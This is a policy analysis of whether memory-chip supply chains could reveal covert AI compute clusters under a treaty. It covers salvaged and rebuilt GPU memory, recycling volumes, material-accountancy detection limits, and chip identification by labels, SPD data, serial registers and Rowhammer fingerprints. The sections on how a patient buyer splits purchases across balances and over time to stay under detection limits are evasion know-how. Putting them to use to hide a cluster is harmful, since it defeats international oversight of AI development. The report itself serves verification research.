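A workshop rebuilding a card to 48 GB can reuse the twelve memory chips from the original card, but it has to find twelve more. Tom's Hardware reported that the chips sold for $24 each on Chinese e-commerce sites, so twelve would cost $288, about two-thirds of the $430 it gives for the whole upgrade. Tom's Hardware doesn't explain where the sellers got them. WhatPSU's *How Chinese Workshops Are Transforming GeForce RTX 4090 GPUs for AI Applications*, a weak source, claims that many workshops take chips from defective cards. This is plausible because Micron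 is the only maker of GDDR6X and meant nearly all of it for Nvidia's cards. A loose chip on a shopping site therefore probably came from a board maker's surplus or another card.

Rebuilding also makes Nvidia's records of the kits it sold to board makers less useful for tracking end use. If a workshop uses memory from a broken 24 GB card to expand a working one to 48 GB, the records still account for every kit, and the original buyers may all have been gamers. But the 48 GB card is now used for AI work and appears in no manufacturer's records.

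### Why a record from the factory loses these chips

Suppose a chain-of-custody record accurately follows a server module from SK hynix to a cloud company's data centre in 2020, and an inspector finds the module in its server in 2023. The company retires the server in 2026, and a recycler then sells the chips, which reach a covert cluster. An auditor would find no false statements in the record from 2020 to 2026, because the module was in its declared use until the server was retired.

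Following the chips further would mean adding to the record who took the module, whether they destroyed or stripped it, and who bought the chips. Recyclers, scrap dealers and small workshops would have to supply that information, but most of them have no contract with a memory maker. A workshop that strips modules from fifty data centres can also discard the labels and mix the chips, as the broker in the last section did.

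Owners could also lie about destruction. A company could report that it shredded 10,000 modules when it shredded 8,000 and sold the rest. Checking this would require an inspector at the shredder or a trustworthy count of what went in. A state that runs a covert cluster could also tell its own cloud companies to hand over their old servers whole, so there would be no sale to detect and no need to remove the chips.

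Most DDR4 was made before anyone could sign the kind of agreement discussed here, so a record that starts with new production would leave it out. Recovered chips can also free new ones for covert use. A company that orders new DDR5 for its computers could build some of those computers with recovered DDR5 and sell the new chips to a covert cluster. Its sales of finished computers would still match its orders of new memory exactly.

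### How much server memory retires each year

There seems to be no published figure for how much DRAM is retired worldwide each year, but data from Sims allow a rough estimate for American hyperscalers. Sims estimates that they have about 8 billion GB of DDR4 installed, and says that companies typically replace enterprise hardware every five to seven years. Dividing the stock by the lifetime gives about 1.1 to 1.6 billion GB retired in an average year.

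| Average life of the memory in service | DDR4 retiring each year at American hyperscalers |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.0 billion GB |
| 5 years | 1.6 billion GB |
| 7 years | 1.1 billion GB |
| 8 years | 1.0 billion GB |

The first and last rows reflect a disagreement reported in Livewire Markets' *While memory stocks soar globally, this ASX name is the local play*. Some analysts expect the replacement cycle to shrink to 24 months, while others put it at seven to eight years now and expect it to fall to five or six. A two-year cycle seems unlikely for ordinary servers during a shortage.

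The estimate assumes that hyperscalers retire equal amounts every year and keep servers about as long as other companies do. But they buy and retire servers in waves, and Sims warned in August that the timing of decommissioning remained variable. The 8 billion GB figure is an internal estimate from a company that wants investors to expect plenty of used memory, but it leaves out DDR5, cloud companies elsewhere and every smaller business that runs servers. A figure above 1 billion GB a year is probably the right order of magnitude, though it could easily be off by a factor of two.

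Much less than that appears to reach the open market. In March, Sims expected to sell 65–70 million GB in its fiscal year to June 2026, about 4–6% of the amount in the five- and seven-year rows. Sims (2026) did not report the final number of gigabytes in its annual results. It reported 16.8 million "repurposed units", up 91%, and said revenue at its electronics arm rose 77% to A$757 million, partly because of higher DDR4 prices. The units can't all be memory it sold, because 65–70 million GB would fill only about 3 million modules at the 16 GB and 32 GB sizes it mostly expected to sell.

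Other companies disclose even less. Resource Recycling reported that Iron Mountain, an American data-management company, took in $169 million from retiring its customers' equipment in the third quarter of 2025, up 65%. The company cited both higher component prices and larger volumes, so revenue is a poor guide to how many chips it handled. If Reconext's Penang site reached 800,000 chips a month, and all were DRAM of 1 or 2 GB, it would process 10–19 million GB a year, or about 1% of the estimate.

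Some of the remaining memory never leaves its owner. ServerNews' *Из-за дефицита памяти Google поставит DDR4 из списанных серверов в новые серверы* (2026) relayed a report in September that Google was stripping its own retired servers and had developed adapters to use their DDR4 in new AI servers. It also says that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google have kept equipment in service for longer, which lowers the retirement rate. Other memory goes to smaller recyclers or into shredders. Reconext says many companies still shred parts that have become valuable.

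### What limits the use of recovered chips

A billion gigabytes of old DDR4 would be of limited use to a covert cluster. AI accelerators use HBM, GDDR or recent LPDDR, and DDR4 chips cannot replace these. DDR4 can serve as main memory in the servers that accelerators plug into, but only if the servers are old enough to accept it or someone builds adapters, as Google did. The recovered DDR4 chips that TrendForce described in 2023 are also slower, at 3,200 million transfers a second per data line, compared with 5,600 to 6,000 million for mainstream DDR5 in 2026.

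Recovered phone memory has a similar problem, because most of the chips are LPDDR4X and Intel's D270 needs LPDDR5X. Even if they were compatible, twenty 4 GB chips would give the card 80 GB, half as much as Intel's own version.

Reliability is harder to judge, because a recovered chip's history is rarely known. An engineer quoted in The Tribune's report said the heat of reballing can cause microscopic cracks. Component makers generally advise against heating a chip to soldering temperature more than three times, according to TechRadar's *Reballed memory could reach 9% of smartphones next year*. The original assembly accounts for at least one heating, and removal, reballing and remounting may add three more, although lasers can reduce the stress by heating only the solder.

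Even a low failure rate per chip can cause frequent failures in a large cluster. Suppose each recovered chip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each month. With 24 of these chips on each card, a cluster of 1,000 cards would lose about 24 cards a month. An operator running many separate copies of a finished model could probably tolerate these losses, but in a long training run that uses all the cards together, each failure could interrupt the work. Mixing chips from different makers and years makes this worse, since they may need different settings and fail at different rates.

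Labour and waste also limit the trade. Finance.ua's *Старі iPhone стануть донорами для нових китайських смартфонів* relays a report that a Chinese recycler bought about 1,000 faulty phones in March 2026 and recovered working parts from just over 600. A faulty phone costs about $15 and a memory chip can sell for as much as $75, so the recycler could still make money. When new chips become cheap again, the same work may lose money. But a government with a covert cluster to supply could keep paying for it, and could skip the internal approvals that take Reconext's customers months or more than a year.

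The limits of salvaging older generations of DRAM will also weaken as newer equipment reaches recyclers. DDR5 servers came into wide use in 2023, so on a five- to seven-year cycle their owners will retire large numbers of them between 2028 and 2030. Phones with LPDDR5X are already in use, and recyclers will eventually have those chips too.

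## How much memory does a covert cluster need compared with what the market moves?

A covert buyer takes memory away from some other use, whether it comes from new chips, surplus stock or salvage. A verifier could try to detect the missing memory by subtracting the amount in declared products from the amount that factories make. Whether this works depends on how large the missing amount is compared with the errors in those two figures.

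### Memory in a cluster of 10,000 accelerators

The memory a cluster needs is the total in its accelerators plus host memory, the main memory of the servers they plug into. Totals this large are easier to count in petabytes (PB), each a million gigabytes, and exabytes (EB), each a thousand petabytes.

Ten thousand cards with 80 GB each, the capacity of Nvidia's H100, hold 0.8 PB. The H100 uses HBM, which brokers and module makers don't normally handle, but a board maker could put 80 GB of LPDDR on a card like Intel's D270.

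A cluster of Qualcomm AI200 cards needs far more memory, because each card has 768 GB of LPDDR. Ten thousand cards hold 7.68 PB and fill about 179 racks. Qualcomm rates each rack at 140 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw about 25 megawatts, which would give a verifier a decent chance of finding it by satellite without tracking any memory.

A cluster built from graphics cards needs the least memory. The rebuilt RTX 4090D cards sold in China have 48 GB in 24 GDDR6X chips, so 10,000 cards hold 0.48 PB in 240,000 chips. A workshop that reuses the twelve chips already on each card needs only 120,000 more. Those would cost about $2.9 million at the $24 per chip that Tom's Hardware reported.

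Host memory can exceed all of this. According to AlphaSense, a market research company, each of Nvidia's Vera server processors uses up to 1.5 terabytes of DRAM. With one Vera for every four accelerators, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need another 3.75 PB, more than four times what the 80 GB cards hold. This is a high estimate, because 1.5 terabytes is the maximum and a covert operator could install less. Older servers could use recovered DDR4 instead, and 3.75 PB is less than 0.4% of what American hyperscalers probably retire in a year.

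### Yearly output and the share a cluster would take

The most direct estimate of world DRAM output is 40 EB for 2026, from unnamed industry experts cited in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, by way of TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025). The Tribune reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI agents could add 15–45 EB of demand by 2030, equal to 26–77% of 2027 supply. This implies a 2027 supply of about 58 EB, more than the 44–46 EB that output would reach at the 10–15% annual growth Commercial Times expects.

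Wafer counts suggest that 40 EB and 58 EB are both at least the right order of magnitude for annual output. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, equates 900,000 wafers a month with roughly 40% of world output, which implies about 27 million wafers a year. Each wafer would then hold about 1.5 terabytes if output is 40 EB, or about 2.1 if it is 58 EB. A wafer with 1,000 working dies of 2 GB each would hold 2 terabytes, and HBM and older production lines get less from a wafer. The calculations below use 40 EB, and a higher figure would make every cluster a smaller share of output.

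The spot market moves between 0.4 and 2 EB a year if its estimated 1–5% share of the DRAM market applies to bytes. Module makers' purchases are harder to estimate. Their 2025 revenue of $21.2 billion was about 14% of the $150.9 billion that IDC's *Worldwide DRAM Market Shares, 2025* gives for all DRAM. Their share of bytes may be lower, because their revenue includes a markup, or higher, because they don't buy HBM, which costs more per gigabyte. HBM was 23% of the DRAM market in 2025, according to the research firm Gartner (2026). If module makers bought a round 10% of output, that would be 4 EB a year.

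| Cluster | Accelerator memory | Share of world output | Share of spot market | Share of module makers' purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cards with 80 GB | 0.8 PB | 0.002% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 AI200 cards | 7.68 PB | 0.02% | 0.4–1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 graphics cards with 48 GB (240,000 chips) | 0.48 PB | 0.001% | 0.02–0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 cards with 80 GB | 8 PB | 0.02% | 0.4–2% | 0.2% |
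| 100,000 AI200 cards | 76.8 PB | 0.2% | 4–19% | 1.9% |
| 100,000 graphics cards with 48 GB (2.4 million chips) | 4.8 PB | 0.01% | 0.2–1.2% | 0.1% |

Host memory on the assumptions above would add about 0.01% of world output to each smaller cluster and 0.1% to each larger one.

Buying memory for 100,000 AI200 cards on the spot market within a year is the only purchase here that would clearly disturb a market. Brokers would notice a buyer taking a tenth of the memory on offer, and prices would probably rise. But anyone building on that scale would want a supply contract, or a partner who has one. CSIS says OpenAI reportedly secured up to 900,000 wafers a month for its Stargate data centres. If that is 40% of world output, or 16 EB a year, a buyer of that size could equip 10,000 AI200 cards with about 0.05% of its order.

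### How material accountancy works

Nuclear inspectors have long had to look for small losses from large flows, in their case of plutonium and uranium. They use material accountancy, which compares what entered a system with what left it and what remains. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to accountancy software from an American nuclear laboratory, sets out the calculation. In words, it is:

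material unaccounted for = inputs − outputs − increase in stock

Suppose a module maker starts the year with 10 million chips, buys 100 million, ships 95 million on modules and ends with 14 million. Its stock should have grown by 5 million but grew by only 4 million, so 1 million chips are unaccounted for. The company may have sold them secretly, miscounted, or thrown away faulty chips without recording them.

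Because of measurement errors, the balance is almost never exactly zero, even when nothing has gone missing. If an honest company could repeat the year many times, its balances would form a bell curve around zero, with a width described by the standard error. About 5% of those balances would be more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, so a verifier who raises the alarm above that threshold accepts a 5% rate of false alarms.

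A real loss shifts the whole curve upwards. For 95% of the shifted curve to lie above the alarm point, its centre has to be another 1.645 standard errors higher. Adding the two distances gives the rule:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × total throughput

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, once used this rule to work out what its inspectors could realistically detect (Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). Lyman cites a calculation by physicist Marvin Miller for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to extract plutonium from spent fuel. With a measurement error of 1% and one stocktaking a year, inspectors could be confident of detecting a loss of plutonium only if it exceeded 246 kg. The IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb.

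### The smallest detectable loss of DRAM

This section assumes that a verifier could measure the world's DRAM balance with a standard error of 0.1% of yearly output. Nuclear inspectors achieve errors of 0.1–1% only with their best laboratory methods, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a tank of acid, because a sealed reel holds a known number of them. But the DRAM balance also depends on wafer yields, assembly losses and stocks at thousands of companies. Two estimates of total output differ by nearly 30% even after adjusting them to the same year. Reducing the error to 0.1% would probably require compulsory, audited reports from every large holder of memory.

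Even then, the standard error is 40 PB and the smallest detectable loss is about 132 PB.

| Cluster | Detectable loss divided by accelerator memory | The same, with host memory included |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cards with 80 GB | 165 | 29 |
| 10,000 AI200 cards | 17 | 12 |
| 10,000 graphics cards with 48 GB | 274 | 31 |
| 100,000 cards with 80 GB | 16 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 AI200 cards | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 graphics cards with 48 GB | 27 | 3.1 |

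All six clusters need less memory than the detection limit of 132 PB, though the one with 100,000 AI200 cards comes close. A loss of 132 PB would supply about 171,000 AI200 cards or 1.6 million 80 GB cards. The draft treaty's cap of 16 H100s amounts to 1,280 GB, about a hundred-thousandth of the detectable loss.

The 95% and 5% targets are conventions. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA's advisers offered their numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. A verifier who thought an even chance of detection was enough to deter cheating could halve the detection limit to about 66 PB. The memory for 100,000 AI200 cards would exceed that limit, but the limit is still more than eight times what 10,000 cards need.

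### Smaller balances

A balance can cover one supplier or product instead of the whole world's DRAM. The total is then smaller, so 0.1% of it is less memory.

| Balance | Approximate yearly total | Smallest detectable loss at 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| All DRAM | 40 EB | 132 PB |
| Samsung | 16 EB | 52 PB |
| All HBM | 4 EB | 13 PB |
| CXMT | 3.6 EB | 12 PB |
| CXMT's LPDDR | 1.4 EB | 4.7 PB |

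These totals are rough. Samsung's total assumes that its share of bytes equals its 39.4% share of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The HBM row uses a forecast by an executive at the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya, reported by TrendForce (2026), that HBM will make up nearly 10% of DRAM demand by bits this year. Counterpoint Research puts CXMT at roughly 9% of the market by bits. The last row is the least certain because the figure for LPDDR's share of CXMT's shipments, "more than 40 percent", comes from an unnamed person quoted in Yicai Global's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*.

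Narrowing the balance to CXMT's LPDDR makes diversion much easier to detect. A verifier would probably detect the diversion within a year of 7.68 PB from that supply, enough for 10,000 cards like the AI200, or of 8 PB, enough for 100,000 cards with 80 GB each. But 10,000 cards with 80 GB each would need only a sixth of the detectable amount.

Limiting the balance to a region wouldn't narrow it much further, because CXMT made 97% of its 2025 sales in greater China, according to Morningstar. It would simplify the paperwork, since most of the first buyers would be under one government, but under a mutual agreement that government might be the one running the cluster.

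Purchases could stand out even more within a single speed grade or package size. If a card worked only with a part that made up 1% of world output, a balance on that part could reveal a loss of 1.3 PB. Designers of a covert card would therefore do well to use the memory that the phone industry buys most, even if the card performed somewhat worse.

### What a patient buyer can do

A narrow balance helps only if the whole loss falls inside it. Suppose a verifier divides world output into 20 equal balances of 2 EB, and the smallest loss it can detect in each is 6.6 PB. It will probably catch a buyer who takes 7.68 PB from one balance. If the buyer instead takes a twentieth of that amount from each, every balance loses only 0.38 PB, and the smallest detectable loss is again 17 times the amount missing.

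Adding the 20 results together doesn't solve the problem. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech showed that, for a fixed rate of false alarms, no combination of smaller balances detects a loss spread over several periods or areas better than one balance over the whole. Dividing the total does help show where an abrupt loss occurred.

More balances also mean more false alarms. If each of the 20 balances has a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the verifier will face at least one in about 64% of years. To bring that figure back to 5%, the verifier has to raise the alarm point in every balance, which increases the smallest detectable loss from 3.29 to about 4.45 standard errors, or 8.9 PB. Memory for 10,000 AI200 cards would then fall below this limit even if it all came from one balance.

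Spreading purchases over time works in much the same way. If CXMT's LPDDR output is 1.4 EB a year, a buyer who diverted 7.68 PB in three months would take about 2% of the quarter's supply, roughly six times the detectable loss for that period. Over two years, the same buyer would take 3.84 PB a year, which is below the yearly detection limit of 4.7 PB. A single balance over both years would probably not reveal the loss either, because its detection limit would be about 9.5 PB.

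More frequent balances make stock-counting errors larger relative to sales, because stocks don't shrink when the period gets shorter. Suppose a module maker holds a year's sales in stock, as Apacer roughly did, and counts it each month with an error of 0.1%. If the errors at the start and end of the month are independent, they combine to about 0.14% of a year's sales, or 1.7% of a month's. The smallest detectable loss is then 5.6% of that month's sales. If the company makes the same mistake in both counts, most of it cancels out, and smaller losses become detectable.

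A verifier could also look for unusual purchases instead of missing chips. Someone who bought 7.68 PB, the memory in 10,000 AI200 cards, on the spot market in three months would take between 1.5% and 8% of the trade, perhaps enough to attract attention. But many honest buyers currently want more than they can get. In Gartner's *Forecast*, Pant (2026) expects DRAM to be 6.3% undersupplied in 2026. On output of 40 EB, that is a shortage of about 2.5 EB, over 300 times the memory in those cards.

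### Assumptions that would reverse the result

Much more accurate counting could reveal that a covert cluster's memory was missing from the world total. To detect the loss of memory for 10,000 AI200 cards, a verifier's count would have to be accurate to about 0.006%, or one chip in 17,000. For 10,000 cards with 80 GB each, the error could be no more than one chip in 165,000. Both are physically possible, since chips are separate objects and a strict enough system could count every one, but that system would have to include brokers and recyclers as well as factories.

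A much larger cluster would also change the answer. If 100,000 AI200 cards had one Vera processor per card instead of one for every four, and each processor had the full 1.5 terabytes of memory, the cluster would need about 227 PB, well above the 132 PB limit.

Tracking would also be easier if covert clusters could use only HBM. Epoch AI found that AI chips consumed over 90% of HBM production in 2025, so most of it ends up in products that an agreement on AI computing would already cover. Ordinary DRAM is spread much more widely. Pant expects servers to take 38% of DRAM by bits in 2026, which leaves about 25 EB for phones, personal computers and everything else. A balance that ended at the factories making these devices would miss chips later recovered from them, and extending it to devices in use would mean accounting for billions of them.

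All these calculations assume that any errors in the reports are honest mistakes. If a phone manufacturer diverts 4,000 chips and reports 4,000 more phones than it built, its accounts will balance however precisely it counts its chips. A memory maker could also understate its yield, or a distributor could claim stock it doesn't have. The verifier would have to check the claims against actual goods, for example by opening a sample of consignments.

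Even a genuine alarm may take years to explain. Lyman describes a Japanese fuel plant where 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator said it was stuck inside the equipment, but measurements of the plutonium there had an error of about 15%, too large to rule out a diversion of 8 kg. After the discrepancy became public, it took more than two years and $100 million of cleaning and new equipment to bring the figure below 10 kg, even though this was a single plant and inspectors knew where to look.

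## Can a single memory chip or module be recognised later?

To connect a missing batch of memory to a covert cluster, a verifier needs an identifier that stayed with the chips through every sale and change of board. A new chip has several identifiers, but those that are easiest to read also tend to be the easiest to lose or fake.

### Labels and markings

Anyone can read the lot number on a reel without touching the chips, but a broker who repacks the chips can print a false label. Labels on modules last longer. They can give the part number, circuit-board layout version, country of manufacture and lot number (Talukder, Menon and colleagues, 2019, *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory*). But if someone moves the chips to a new board, the label stays on the old module.

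Markings on the package stay with the chip. Small packages don't have room for a full part number, so Micron prints a short code on them and offers an online decoder, according to its *441b* (2022), a datasheet for automotive LPDDR5X. The full part number identifies only the type of chip. In Micron's *GDDR7 product brief*, it encodes the memory family, configuration, package, die revision and speed, and every chip of that type has the same number. Many packages also carry a date code, and some carry a batch (or lot) code. These could narrow a chip down to a particular week or batch, but a batch may contain many thousands of chips.

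An inspector can usually read the markings on a chip's package without removing the chip from its board, after taking off any heatsink. The markings survive reballing because the solder is on the other side. But a dishonest trader can sand off the old markings and print new ones, and some chips carry only a module maker's logo.

If the package is blank or suspicious, a laboratory can open it and examine the die. For example, TechInsights' *Micron D1β LPDDR5X DRAM Transistor Characterization Report* identifies a memory die from an iPhone 15 Pro as Micron's Y52P design, gives its size as 7.02 by 5.24 millimetres and names the manufacturing process. Such features are very hard to fake, because a forger would have to fabricate a different die. Analysts have also used them to identify the memory in a Huawei phone. But a factory prints the same pattern on every die of a given design, so it can't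 distinguish one die from another. Opening the package also normally destroys the chip, so inspectors could open only a small sample.

### The description stored on a module

Every standard plug-in module has a small extra chip that holds its serial presence detect (SPD) data, which the computer reads at start-up to configure the memory. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, defines the contents of this data. It has announced rules for all its standard DDR5 modules (JEDEC, 2022) and for modules that carry LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X (JEDEC, 2024). Memory soldered directly to a phone or an AI card isn't on a module and normally has no SPD chip.

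Samsung's *Serial Presence Detect* (2018), a table for one of its modules, has fields for the module's maker, the place, year and week of manufacture, and a serial number. SPD data also has fields for the part number and the DRAM chips' maker. It doesn't list a serial number for each chip.

SPD data is by far the easiest identifier to collect. Ordinary software can read it on a running computer without anyone opening the case, and a cloud company could gather it from thousands of servers at once. To read it from a loose module, an inspector needs only a cheap reader.

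SPD data is also easy to change. Talukder and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that counterfeiters can rewrite it to make a module look genuine or better than it is. The maker's code offers little protection, because JEDEC sells new codes for $500 and a forger could copy Samsung's. Even honest recycling separates DRAM chips from their original SPD data, because the SPD chip stays on the old board when the DRAM chips are removed. The module maker that reuses them writes new SPD data, with a new serial number and a recent date.

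### Identity inside the chip itself

An identity stored in the DRAM chip would survive repacking and a move to another module, but only some DRAM families have one.

| Family | Maker's code in the chip | Unique serial number in the chip |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Yes | Yes |
| LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X | Yes | Space for one, but it is unclear whether makers fill it |
| DDR5 | Unclear (the SPD data normally names the chip's maker) | Unclear |
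| GDDR7 | Probably, as in earlier generations of GDDR | Unclear |

HBM has the best identifier. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015) requires every device to have a read-only register that records its manufacturer, the place, year and week it was made, and a unique serial number. The 34-bit serial number allows about 17 billion values. The register can be read through a test port at any time without disturbing the stored data. The 2015 standard covers early generations of HBM, but Cadence, which sells chip-design software, describes reading a unique ID through the same port in its products for HBM up to HBM3.

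In a finished accelerator, the wires to this port normally run inside the package, so an inspector would probably need support from the processor or help from its maker to read the number. But HBM stacks are hard to remove from the package, so a single record could permanently link a stack to a particular accelerator. HBM has the best identifier of the memory families, but brokers and module makers rarely handle it.

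LPDDR5 is more relevant to a covert cluster that avoids HBM. Kozlowski's *LPDDR5 SDRAM compliant to JEDEC JESD209-5*, a file from the Linux operating system, describes an eight-byte serial ID that the host processor can read from the chip. Eight bytes would be enough to give every memory chip ever made its own number, but the file doesn't specify whether memory makers do this, and six of the eight bytes in its example are zeros. Comparing the IDs from a few dozen phones of the same model would probably show whether each chip has a different number.

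The maker's code is better established. JEDEC keeps a separate list of codes for low-power memory, and LPDDR5 chips store their maker's code in a register. Rayson, a company in Shenzhen, sells a 4 GB LPDDR5X chip under its own part number, but its *LPDDR5/5X Datasheet* (2024) gives the code in the chip's register as Micron's. An inspector who found this chip on an AI card could see from the register that Micron had made the dies, even if every invoice named only Rayson. The inspector would then know to ask Micron about the batch, though the code alone wouldn't identify it.

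Chip makers also commonly burn a lot number, wafer number and wafer position into each die for their own use. If DRAM makers do this, they could probably read the numbers with private test commands and trace a chip back to its wafer. A treaty could require them to share this ability with inspectors. That would be cheaper than adding a new serial number, and it might also cover chips already in use.

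### Why memory can't report itself

Proposals for tracking AI processors often rely on the processor to take part. A processor can run a program that signs a message with a secret key stored in the chip. A distant computer can then time the reply to work out the farthest away the processor could be.

DRAM can't report its own identity to a verifier, because it only stores bits and returns them on command. It runs no programs and has no network connection. A verifier gets a chip's serial number only if the machine that holds the chip reads the number and passes it on. In a covert cluster, the operator controls that machine, and could keep it offline or change its software to report serial numbers copied from memory chips in phones.

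Inspectors therefore have to read the chips with equipment they trust, which they can do only after finding the cluster. Identifiers can't help them find it, but can help them work out where its memory came from. Identifiers may be more useful in places that inspectors visit anyway. For example, an inspector could compare the modules in a declared data centre with a list from the previous visit and see which were missing.

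### Recognising memory by its behaviour

Each DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh every cell, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Because of small manufacturing differences, some cells leak faster than others, and some take slightly longer to read. A tester can expose these differences by operating the memory outside its limits, for example by waiting too long between refreshes or reading too soon, and recording which bits come back wrong. Nobody can rub off the resulting pattern, or overwrite it as they could SPD data.

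Talukder and colleagues used early reading to identify a module's maker. They bought 25 DDR3 modules from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, and sorted them into seven classes by maker, part number, board layout and SPD version. They wrote four simple patterns to each module, such as all ones or alternating ones and zeros, then read the data back, allowing 5 nanoseconds for a step that normally gets 10 to 15. From the errors in each row of cells, they calculated 26 features, such as how many bits had flipped and how closely the flips clustered.

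For each class of module, researchers trained a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) on a single module. They then ran it on the other 24 modules, row by row, and it accepted the rows that resembled its own class. For one class of Micron modules, the classifier accepted about 99% of the rows in other modules of that class and never more than 0.2% of the rows in a module from another class. The results for Samsung and SK Hynix were less clear. Only 57% of the rows in the worst Samsung module were accepted, and an SK Hynix classifier accepted 29% of the rows in one module from another class. Still, counting a module as genuine when the classifier accepted more than 40% of its rows would have sorted every module correctly in the four classes where this comparison worked. Small changes in voltage and a rise of 15°C made little difference.

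The other three classes were too small. Two had only one module each, which left no second module to test. The third had two Micron modules, and the classifier trained on one rejected every row of the other. The researchers found that both labels gave the same board layout, but the second module's board had a different one. They concluded that the second module was either fake or mislabelled. The method is meant to catch such modules, but this was a chance finding from only one module.

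This test identifies a maker and a type of module, but a verifier needs much more than that to trace a batch. Talukder and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect chips that a genuine factory made in excess of its orders. It might also fail on recovered chips. The classifiers could tell apart two SK Hynix classes that differed only in their board layout and SPD version. If the board affects the errors, a chip moved to a new board may no longer match the model for its old board.

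### Fingerprints for individual modules

Telling apart two modules of the same type requires a more detailed pattern. The best-tested method uses Rowhammer, a weakness of DRAM in which rapid, repeated access to one row makes neighbouring rows lose charge, flipping some of their bits. The vulnerable bits differ from module to module.

*FPHammer* (2022) proposes using these flips to identify computers. An administrator has a computer run a program that flips bits, then compares the locations of the flips with stored fingerprints. If nothing matches, the administrator records the computer as a new device.

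The same bits don't flip every time, which complicates fingerprinting. In *FP-Rowhammer*, Venugopalan, Lowe-Power and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by hammering the same memory repeatedly and recording how often each bit flipped. They tested 98 DDR4 modules in six sets of identical modules, from two large manufacturers. They could take a fingerprint in less than five seconds, and accuracy didn't fall over ten days.

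The reported accuracy is 99.91%, but precision and recall are more informative. The method never mistook one module for another (100% precision), and it recognised a previously measured module 97.06% of the time (recall). Accuracy is higher than recall because most comparisons were between different modules, which the method always told apart. If inspectors tested 100 modules from a batch with stored fingerprints, they could expect to match about 97, and a dozen matches would be enough to show where the batch had gone.

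Several questions remain before anyone could rely on this for tracing.

- **Time.** Server memory may be in use for five to seven years before anyone resells it, hundreds of times longer than the ten-day test. Ageing or the heat of reballing might change which bits flip.
- **Moves.** Venugopalan and colleagues fingerprinted whole modules, in which several chips together make up each row. Each chip's weak cells should go with it to a new module, but the verifier would have to separate the chips' contributions and match them one by one.
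- **Newer memory.** Micron's *DDR5 Spec* (2021) and the company's GDDR7 brief both include error correction on the chip, which can repair a flipped bit before the computer sees it. Rayson lists extra refreshes for heavily used rows, a defence against Rowhammer, as required for its LPDDR5X chip. These features protect users but may also hide the fingerprint.
- **Access.** An inspector can unplug a module and put it in a trusted tester. Memory soldered to an AI card is harder, because the inspector has to run the test through the card's own processor or remove the chips.

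Memory makers could help inspectors recognise chips from the newer families by giving them a test mode that turns error correction off. That mode would also make Rowhammer attacks easier, so makers would have good reason to refuse or to guard it closely.

### Would fingerprints work for millions of chips?

Taking fingerprints on this scale looks expensive but possible. At 2 GB per chip, world output of 40 EB is about 20 billion chips a year. If each chip took five seconds, the work would need about 3,200 test stations running continuously. Memory makers already test every chip, and they could test many at once. At 10 kilobytes per fingerprint, a year's output would need only about 200 terabytes of storage.

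The search is more doubtful, because a larger collection gives more chances of a false match. The 98 modules form 4,753 pairs. Finding no false match among that many independent pairs would show, with 95% confidence, only that the false-match rate is below roughly 1 in 1,600. At that rate, a search through a million fingerprints would return about 630 wrong modules.

The true rate is probably far lower. Venugopalan and colleagues calculate that even a few flipped bits can distinguish an enormous number of modules. A 2 MB block of memory has nearly 17 million bits, and there are about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> ways to choose which three flip. A trillion modules would contain only about 10<sup>16</sup> such blocks. But the calculation assumes that the flips are independent and that the same bits flip every time, and the second assumption is false. Only a much larger experiment could show how often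 two modules look alike in practice.

If a module's SPD data gives a serial number, an inspector could compare the module with just the fingerprint stored for that number, which is much easier than searching the whole collection. A mismatch would suggest that someone had copied or rewritten the SPD data. The method doesn't work for recovered chips on new modules, the chips that most need a fingerprint.

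For the test that Talukder and colleagues propose, a maker would train one model per class on one or a few genuine modules and publish it. Makers wouldn't have to disclose their designs, but they would need a new model whenever they changed a part or a board layout. The 25 modules in the study had only six part numbers but already needed seven classes. For individual fingerprints, makers would have to test and record every chip before selling it. Memory already in use would be missing from the records unless its owners agreed to test it, and a government that planned to cheat could tell its own memory maker to leave some chips out.

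### Has a chip been used before?

A verifier may also want to know whether a chip is new or recovered. Most research on this concerns SRAM, a faster kind of memory found inside processors. When an SRAM cell gets power, it settles at either one or zero. In a new chip, about half the cells settle at each value, and long use shifts the balance. Earlier tests only separated used chips from new ones, but *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) estimates how long chips from real deployments have been in use.

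Even for SRAM, the test depends on what the chip stored. If it held ones and zeros about equally often, the ageing may leave no consistent shift. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) describes ageing 22 chips for an hour at 80°C and raised voltage while writing random data to them. The number of ones shifted unpredictably. Another measure looked more promising, but the researchers had only two chips of each part number, so they couldn't say how well it would work in general.

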